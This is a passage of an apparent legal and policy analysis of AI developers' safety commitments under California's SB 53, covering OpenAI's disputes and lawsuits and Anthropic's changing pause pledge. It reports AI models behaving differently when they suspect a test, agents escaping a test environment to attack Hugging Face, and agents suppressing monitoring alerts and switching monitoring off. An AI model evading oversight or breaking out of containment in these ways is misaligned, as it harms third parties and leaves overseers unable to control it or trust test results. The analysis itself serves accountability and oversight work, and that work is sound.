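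How much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test greatly affects what the test can show. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 runs and says it suspects a test in 480 of them. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, 500 clean runs suggest a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent. If only the other 20 runs are informative, the rate could be as high as 14 per cent. A developer that hasn't measured the effect doesn't know which of these figures it is relying on. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the document that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but according to cheema it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

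Experts can also disagree about why a model's behavior improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. While that dispute is open, a developer could reasonably hold either view, but it would be less reasonable to base a release on one without mentioning the other.

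Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend against dismissing an alarming result because the model thought the situation was simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

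Relying on a reassuring test result probably stops being reasonable when the developer has evidence that the model recognises such tests, hasn't checked whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, and bases the release mainly on that result. A developer can avoid this by using evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. For example, it can directly test a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, and the result won't depend on whether the model recognises the test.

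Whether a belief was reasonable also depends on when the developer held it. In 2023 a developer could have trusted a clean behavioural test without much thought, but Bengio and colleagues published a general warning in February 2026, and AISI's figures have been public since 2 December. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could not easily claim later that they didn't know, because they have described the problem themselves. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

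### Weak beliefs and defensible ones

A missing record is often the first sign that a belief had little support. Under California's Evidence Code, a judge or jury should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. If a company keeps detailed logs of everything else but has only the chief executive's recollection of a release decision, perhaps nobody really made that decision.

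Reasons written after the release are also suspect, especially if they appear only after a complaint. Busy people sometimes write up decisions late, so the challenger should look for the same reasons in messages from the time. If those messages discuss only the launch date and safety first comes up in the later memo, the memo is weak evidence of the developer's reasons at the time.

Staff dissent is hard to interpret as evidence that a belief was unreasonable. If no one recorded an objection to a release, the model may have been safe, or staff may have learned not to object. If someone did object, the developer can still have overruled them and held a reasonable belief, provided that someone with the relevant expertise considered and answered the objection.

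A changed definition matters most when the change came after the results. Suppose a company tests its model in January, finds that it is high risk, and redefines "high risk" in February. A challenger should apply the old definition to the January results. A company that changed the definition before testing may have done so because it learned something new. The justification that SB 53 requires for a material change may help to show what prompted it.

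A defensible belief is usually supported by a full, dated release file that also states what the tests could not show. It helps if an outsider who was free to disagree saw the same evidence, and if the developer decided beforehand what result would make it delay the release. The developer's later conduct also matters. If it said in March that its safeguards were adequate, kept checking, and restricted the model in April when attacks began to succeed, a court has good reason to think it meant what it said in March.

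## What happened when commitments were challenged in California

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had also faced a second accusation from the same group, a state investigation and three lawsuits in San Francisco. All the claims against it are still allegations.

### An "ambiguous" clause about hacking

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a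 nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

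The two readings differ only for a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long. A drafter could sensibly leave such a model out, because the safeguards are meant to contain a model that turns against its developer, and a model that can't stay on task for more than an hour is less able to do that. But a cautious drafter could just as sensibly include it, so that the safeguards don't depend on an ability that is hard to measure. The purpose of the clause therefore doesn't settle which reading is right.

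The wording probably favours the Midas Project. If the framework had plainly made autonomy a second condition, OpenAI could have quoted it instead of calling the text ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project also said that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. OpenAI could have done so easily, since SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework.

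Publishing the explanation with the model helps OpenAI somewhat, because a court would be more suspicious of a reading that a company first offered after an accusation. But OpenAI already knew by then that the model had reached the high level and that the broader reading would require more work. If a court saw the explanation as a material change to the framework rather than a clarification, OpenAI would also have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

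Even if a court accepts OpenAI's reading, the company's defence also depends on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Assuming the safeguards were missing, a challenger needs to win on only one of these two points.

OpenAI is more likely than not to win on the second point, because there is no accepted test for long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, which are easier tests used in place of a direct measurement, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the Attorney General would have to prove the violation in an enforcement case, so a lack of proof either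 way would favour the company.

The evidence a challenger needs therefore also depends on which reading applies. On the Midas Project's reading, an outsider can learn from OpenAI's own announcement that the duty applies, and then ask whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI's reading makes the duty depend on an internal judgment about something the company says it can't yet measure definitively, even though a risk level was supposed to trigger the disputed clause.

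OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, needed much less interpretation. It concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI undertakes in the framework to assess each new model and give it a "risk tier" from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own mitigations.

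OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards gave no tier for any of them in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, and particularly emphasized the missing assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its other document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It described the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

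Based on that reply, OpenAI might argue that the governance framework describes work it does under the Preparedness Framework and does not promise a second set of assessments. This defence is plausible for hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and a reader could reasonably treat that as an assessment of the same risk under a different label. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk at all, according to the Midas Project.

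OpenAI might instead have assigned the tiers privately. As Forlini describes it, the promise is to assess and assign, so the absence of a tier from a system card shows only that OpenAI did not publish one. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published at least a summary of the loss-of-control assessments if it did them, and if it didn't, it appears to have broken its framework. The Attorney General could plead both violations in the alternative without knowing which had occurred.

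How much a summary must contain is open to some argument. OpenAI could say that it may describe the results without using the numbers one to three. It could also say that harmful manipulation is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term. The governance framework serves both SB 53 and European Union law, and the EU's code of practice lists the same four categories, so the framework may include harmful manipulation only for Europe. Neither argument explains why the system cards had no section on loss of control.

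The number of violations is also uncertain. Three releases with four missing tiers each make twelve omissions. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, the penalty could be $3 million if a court counted each release as a violation, or $12 million, about two hours of OpenAI's revenue, if it counted each missing tier.

This complaint hardly depends on what OpenAI believed about Astra's safety. Its executives could have had excellent reasons to think the model was under control and still have failed to assign or report a tier. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 but then "have to follow through". His group could make its case from four public documents, the framework and the three system cards.

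### Hugging Face and the first responses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Iowa, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to Altman on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general did not sign the letter. The signatories wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not rely on SB 53, which they have no power to enforce, or on anything in OpenAI's frameworks.

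They did ask OpenAI to stop the type of test that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. They also asked it to preserve eleven categories of documents, and warned that a court could punish it for losing them. One category covers any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. If an engineer had warned that nobody was watching the agents, that warning would fall in this category and be some of the best available evidence of what the company knew. The letter was a demand, not a court order, so it did not require OpenAI to stop the tests. But destroying relevant records is risky once a company expects to be sued, even if nobody has written to it.

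One of the signatories, Florida's James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he accused the company of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. This allegation is about whether OpenAI had a basis for believing ChatGPT was safe, so Florida could succeed on it without proving that the company privately thought ChatGPT was dangerous.

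A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This case, too, does not rely on OpenAI's promises. LASST answers the objection that the agents did the hacking by citing a California statute, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

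The hardest part of LASST's case will probably be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can't blame its agents, because the autonomy defence is barred, but LASST still has to show that someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. LASST also doesn't own the computers that the agents attacked. The computer-crime law gives a civil claim to owners and lessees who suffered a loss, so a group like LASST has to sue under another law and show standing there.

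California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena followed at the end of September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

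If Bonta is right, the state had to sue without the internal records that would best show what OpenAI's leaders believed. That may partly explain why his case depends so little on their beliefs.

### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, but not SB 53. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that cites the complaint, gives the fullest account of the remedies: an injunction, an order to give up profits, an end to the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. SB 53 has separate penalties of up to $1 million.

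Bonta's opening allegations against OpenAI do not depend on SB 53. He alleges that the company misled the public about how it tests its models, and that its testing endangers the public regardless of what the company said about it. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a business practice that violates another statute.

The complaint paraphrases several assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave the public: that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, that it had robust monitoring, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing real damage. Bonta's first allegation is that these assurances were misleading, because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

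The complaint cites the broken policies as evidence that the assurances were misleading. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could respond to a claim under SB 53 by arguing that this voluntary framework doesn't bind it, but that argument is little help against a claim of deception. If a company says it monitors its models continuously and it doesn't, the statement is misleading even if the company never had a duty to monitor them.

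The Unfair Competition Law also makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on its good intentions. SB 53 excuses a false statement that the developer made honestly and reasonably. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statements. OpenAI might argue that SB 53's exemption should also apply to unfair-competition claims. But in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks such a claim only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53's exemption does neither, because it limits only the subdivision that contains it.

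OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack could help or hurt it, depending on what it promised. If it had promised to run dangerous tests only if it believed they were contained, its ignorance of the escape would help, because it could honestly have believed that the agents were contained. If it promised constant oversight, the same ignorance is close to an admission that it broke the promise.

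*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes more evidence of this kind. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. According to the complaint, it also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Much of the state's evidence therefore comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to report such incidents voluntarily, because a company that had looked less carefully or published less would have been harder to sue.

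The exact wording will matter a great deal at trial. "Constant oversight" describes something that either happened or didn't. "Robust monitoring" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue that robust monitoring can still miss things. The state's case will be weaker if the original statements contain phrases such as "we aim to" or "we believe" that the paraphrases leave out. The state would then have to prove that OpenAI had no such aim or belief, or that readers would have taken the phrases to imply more testing and monitoring than OpenAI had done.

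The public nuisance claim does not need a promise. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against members of a street gang and explained that a public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares. A court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social usefulness of the activity. The company's opinion that its tests were safe enough does not decide that question.

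A company's knowledge can still count against it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta seems to have this kind of argument in mind. In his complaint, he points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

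Bonta criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models while it experiments on them. OpenAI has a serious defence, because developers do this partly to find out how dangerous a model could be if someone else removed its safeguards. A safety framework that depends on measured capabilities needs such tests, and a rule that discouraged them could leave everyone knowing less about the models on sale. The state can reply that it objects to weak containment and lack of supervision, not to the testing, and that a model without safeguards needs a stronger sandbox than one with them.

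OpenAI has so far given a different answer in public. Boone reports that Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading labs had found. He listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. If other careful developers had the same problem, that would help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable, although following industry custom is not a complete defence. It wouldn't help much with the deception claim, since a rival's failures don't make OpenAI's description of its own monitoring accurate. The later improvements may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary.

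If the state wins, the penalties could be trivial or large, depending on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts as one, at $2,500 for each of two defendants, the total is $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. If each misleading communication to a customer counts, the total could be far larger. The injunction is likely to matter more. Bonta could ask for specific requirements, such as a person on duty whenever an unsafeguarded model runs, and OpenAI would then have to obey them whether or not it thought them necessary. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. That makes it harder to argue that a short pause is impossible.

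A defendant in California normally has at least 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before mid-December 2026. Until then, its defense consisted of what Pusateri had told reporters.

### Why SB 53 may not have reached the attack

SB 53's absence from the title page needs explaining, because an attack by escaped AI agents sounds like exactly what the law was written for. There are reasonable arguments, some stronger than others, that the law did not cover the incident.

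The simplest argument is that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, and nobody has reported harm anywhere near that scale at Hugging Face. This is a good argument against a duty to report a safety incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that an attack meant to steal the answers to a test did not show such a risk.

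The argument is weaker against the duty to follow a framework, because a company can break that duty even if no harm occurs. If OpenAI's legal framework required continuous monitoring of dangerous tests, and OpenAI didn't monitor them, it had already violated the duty before the agents reached Hugging Face. The state would only have to show that the clause was part of the company's approach to catastrophic risk.

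One of the models involved was unreleased, but SB 53 requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. That requirement would weaken any argument a developer could also make that the law is mainly about released models. It is less clear whether running a model in a test counts as "use". A court might well decide that it does, since agents can do as much damage in a test as at work, but OpenAI could contest this.

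Finally, the strongest monitoring promise that Bonta is reported to rely on comes from the Preparedness Framework. By July, OpenAI had named another document as its framework under SB 53, so a claim under that law would have begun with a dispute about which document counted. The state could avoid all these arguments by suing for deception and nuisance, though the maximum penalty per violation would be much lower. It could also get an injunction, which is not available under SB 53 when a developer violates its framework.

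### Five developers in one suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a much more ambitious case. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

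The five companies' frameworks are very different. Meta's 2025 version rules out releasing a high-risk model, while Anthropic's current policy leaves most decisions to two named people. If the nonprofits had to prove a broken commitment, they would need five separate cases. An argument that developing such models is itself unfair to the public can apply to all five, whether or not a framework contains the word "determine".

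The leaders' warnings are useful evidence, but they prove less about any framework than they might seem to. A chief executive might say in an interview that advanced AI has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, then sign a determination that this year's model is safe enough to release. Both statements can be sincere, because the first is about where the technology may lead and the second is about a single model. The executive may also think the danger is greater if less careful companies take the lead. A challenger would need more specific evidence, such as an internal message saying that this model's safeguards didn't work.

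Unlike the Attorney General, the nonprofits must first establish standing by showing that they lost money or property, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

The nonprofits also have to persuade a judge that the practice is "unfair", which California courts define inconsistently in cases brought by consumers. Some courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already declared. The nonprofits could point to SB 53 as a declaration that catastrophic AI risk matters. The companies would answer that the legislature considered that risk and chose to require publication and let companies write their own rules instead of imposing a ban. The nonprofits could partly rebut this with *Cel-Tech*, in which the court distinguished between failing to prohibit something and permitting it.

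A judge may also be reluctant to decide whether five companies should stop developing their main products. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeal court refused to hear an unfair-competition claim that would have drawn it into the economics of health insurance, which it considered a job for legislators. The question here is at least as large, so the nonprofits' suit is probably the least likely of the three to get the order it seeks, although a narrower claim about a particular false statement might survive. As in Bonta's case, the companies' deadline to respond had not arrived by early December.

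### Which wording was easier to attack

Promises to do something visible were the easiest to challenge. The Midas Project could see that the risk tiers were missing without a subpoena, an expert or a source inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's reply addressed the document's role more than the omission. Descriptions of current practice were the next easiest. Bonta needed facts from inside the company to challenge the claim of "constant oversight", but a single unnoticed escape was enough to cast doubt on it.

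The clause about GPT-5.3-Codex looked like a firm rule until OpenAI read a second condition into it. The dispute then shifted to an ability that nobody could measure well. Vague technical conditions can protect a company almost as well as wording that expressly refers to the company's own judgment.

| What the developer wrote or said | What an outsider could show without internal records | The developer's best reply |
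|---|---|---|
| It will give each model a risk tier | No tier in the published system cards | Another document covers the same assessment |
| It tests under constant oversight | It learned of an escape from the victim | The original statement was more qualified |
| High cyber risk requires extra safeguards | The company announced that the model was high risk | The rule also requires long-range autonomy, which the model lacked |
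| It will go ahead if it determines that the remaining risk is acceptable | Very little | It made the determination |

None of the disputes described here was mainly about a clause of the last type. The Midas Project questioned OpenAI's judgment about autonomy, but only as a fallback in case its own reading of the framework failed. Bonta, LASST and the nonprofits based their cases on statements of fact or on general law. This suggests that lawyers with strong reasons to attack OpenAI's decisions thought other arguments were more likely to succeed. It doesn't prove that a determination of acceptable risk can't be challenged, since people with a choice of targets tend to pick the easier ones, and a prosecutor who obtained the right internal email might decide to challenge such a determination.

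## What firmer wording costs

The promises that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026 were those outsiders could check. A developer's lawyers could conclude that the company should publish fewer such promises, so advocates of firmer wording have to consider how companies will respond. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk also think that firm promises can make a company less safe. Their main example is Anthropic, which implied for more than two years that it would pause if it could not make its models safe enough, then withdrew the pledge in February 2026.

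### How the pause pledge came and went

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Its central promise, which blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would pause training or delay a release if its models' capabilities grew faster than the company could put the required safeguards in place.

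Every version also had an exception, which at first was narrow and sat in a footnote. GovAI traces how it grew:

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | A model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready | Another developer passing that threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
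| 3.0, February 2026 | It had a clear lead, or its competitors had strong safeguards | Neither condition being true |

Before 2026, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 of its safety policy starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but the stricter future measures, such as security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades publicly.

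### The case for leaving judgment with the developer

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint helps only if others show it too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also doubted that one company could build some of the safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

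A second reason was that test results were ambiguous. By early 2026, Anthropic wrote, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

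Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the old version gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean a pause. He thinks promising to pause unilaterally was a mistake from the start, since nobody could say years ahead when a pause would help. In the politics of early 2026, he expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He does not rule out that such a pause could one day be right.

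Karnofsky concludes that a company does more about safety when its targets are difficult but achievable, even if nothing forces it to stop when it misses one. The requirement to make filters resist jailbreaks got many departments to work together on something they might otherwise have neglected. This didn't happen with the requirement to withstand state-backed attackers, because it seemed too far out of reach.

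GovAI first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping the pledge but later viewed the change more favourably. It thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse. But GovAI had never thought a pause was likely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI would rather companies were open about their limits than made promises they would not keep.

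### Rules that fit the science badly

Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. The first policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale, which nobody could measure with confidence.

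This is good evidence that firm rules can misdirect safety work. The policy was voluntary and carried no penalty, so the firm wording itself caused the problem. Under SB 53, a three-day delay could in principle have been a violation, though probably a minor one.

The rules that failed dictated how and when to test, so they don't show that every firm rule would fail. A firm threshold can also work when test results are ambiguous, because a company can decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a crossing. Anthropic did more or less that in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the biological risk. The drawback is that the rule will sometimes apply to a model that is safe.

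Waiting for better science is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that early measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A developer left to make the decision still has to choose which mistake to risk, and most of the harm from a wrong choice could fall on other people.

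### Thresholds too high to matter

If crossing a threshold is burdensome, the company that sets it has a reason to set it too high to cross. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this temptation when it explained the 2026 rewrite. It wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic's rule on outside review shows a milder form of the problem. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic must obtain one only for models above what GovAI calls "a very high bar", and only if the public report is heavily redacted. Karnofsky has said that the bar would ideally be somewhat lower, but qualified reviewers were scarce and Anthropic did not want to commit before it knew it could find one. Even so, it was already running trial reviews of models that didn't need them, which was more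 than it was willing to promise.

In two other cases Anthropic changed a requirement at about the time it began to matter. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it concluded, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to write that explanation.

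There are innocent explanations for the timing, though it looks suspicious. Anthropic said the threats behind the 2025 standard did not require protection against those insiders. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, a year before Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published a report on that model's potential for sabotage, even though it said the model had not crossed the threshold.

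The policy was voluntary, so legal penalties did not cause these changes. The problem is that one company chose the threshold, the consequence of crossing it and the date of any revision. A legislature or a standards body would have less reason to set the threshold too high, though developers would lobby it to do so.

### Vaguer promises once a penalty exists

Suppose one company promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs two. Under SB 53, only the first has broken its framework, although it did far more testing. A law that required eight tests from every company would penalise only the second. Any vagueness SB 53 causes therefore comes from penalising companies for missing standards they wrote themselves, and a common minimum would remove much of the incentive to write vague ones.

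It is much less clear that companies have responded in this way. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would, among other things, make developers accountable for their frameworks or liable to penalties. In December 2025, Anthropic published a document for complying with the law, separate from its voluntary policy. It removed the pause pledge from the voluntary policy less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

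Other evidence suggests that penalties did not cause the vaguer wording, although that sequence is what one would expect if they had. Thomas says the discussions began months before the governor signed SB 53, and Anthropic did not mention penalties in its published reasons. The pledge was in the voluntary document, which SB 53 may not cover. xAI had weakened its promise to notify law enforcement by August 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill. SB 53's penalties are too small to worry a company of this size, although a lawsuit that exposes its internal emails might.

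### Less candour about risk

A developer may also be less open if an admission triggers a burdensome duty or gives a prosecutor evidence. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account deserves weight because it embarrasses his employer, but it also supports a change he had spent a year advocating.

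Anthropic's later conduct fits his theory. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, when doing so no longer implied a pause. Under the old policy, a similar announcement could have forced it to stop, meet a security standard that it considered out of reach, or rely on the exception. But the announcement was in a share-sale filing, and investors may sue a company that leaves important facts out of such a document, so the threat of liability may have encouraged candour.

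A company that is punished only when it admits a problem has a reason to keep quiet, but that reason weakens if it can also be punished for hiding one. SB 53 does some of both, since it penalises misleading statements as well as broken commitments. A cautious executive might still say less in interviews, where nothing requires her to speak. The exemption for honest and reasonable statements should reduce that effect, but nobody appears to have measured it.

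California's case against OpenAI is more worrying because it relies heavily on the company's own disclosures, which could tempt developers to stop looking for such incidents. Firm wording is only part of the cause, and developers will be less tempted if the law also penalises them for failing to look.

### A delay that nobody had promised

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause that the company's policy did not require. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also disclosed that Anthropic had held back some new models from general release because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic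 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

This is the best evidence so far that a company can restrain itself without a binding promise. It also weakens the claim that pausing alone is ruinous, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. But investors might react differently to a delay of six months than to one of six weeks. Mowshowitz wrote in the spring that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself, but this delay probably does not qualify.

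Anthropic's other plans show how much competition still limits what it will do alone. Amodei wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes.

Outsiders also cannot hold Anthropic to the delay. Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition depends on the company's own satisfaction, much like the one about shopping-centre leases in *Mattei*, but here there is no contract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a larger promise of the same kind. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

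Some critics reject the reasoning behind such a short delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. On this view, a pause can help solve the collective action problem because other parties may not negotiate with someone who is still racing. Karnofsky would answer that the leader of a race can propose a truce more credibly than someone who has dropped out. Neither claim has been tested much, and Lifland's is mainly about what a country should do, so it gives only limited support to a promise by one company.

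### What outsiders can rely on

Critics argue that outsiders learn nothing new from a promise that only its maker can judge. People who trust Anthropic's leaders can expect them to act sensibly without a promise, and a promise to follow their own judgment gives no assurance to those who distrust them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, made a similar point in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that the purpose of a commitment is to let people rely on it when circumstances become unfavourable.

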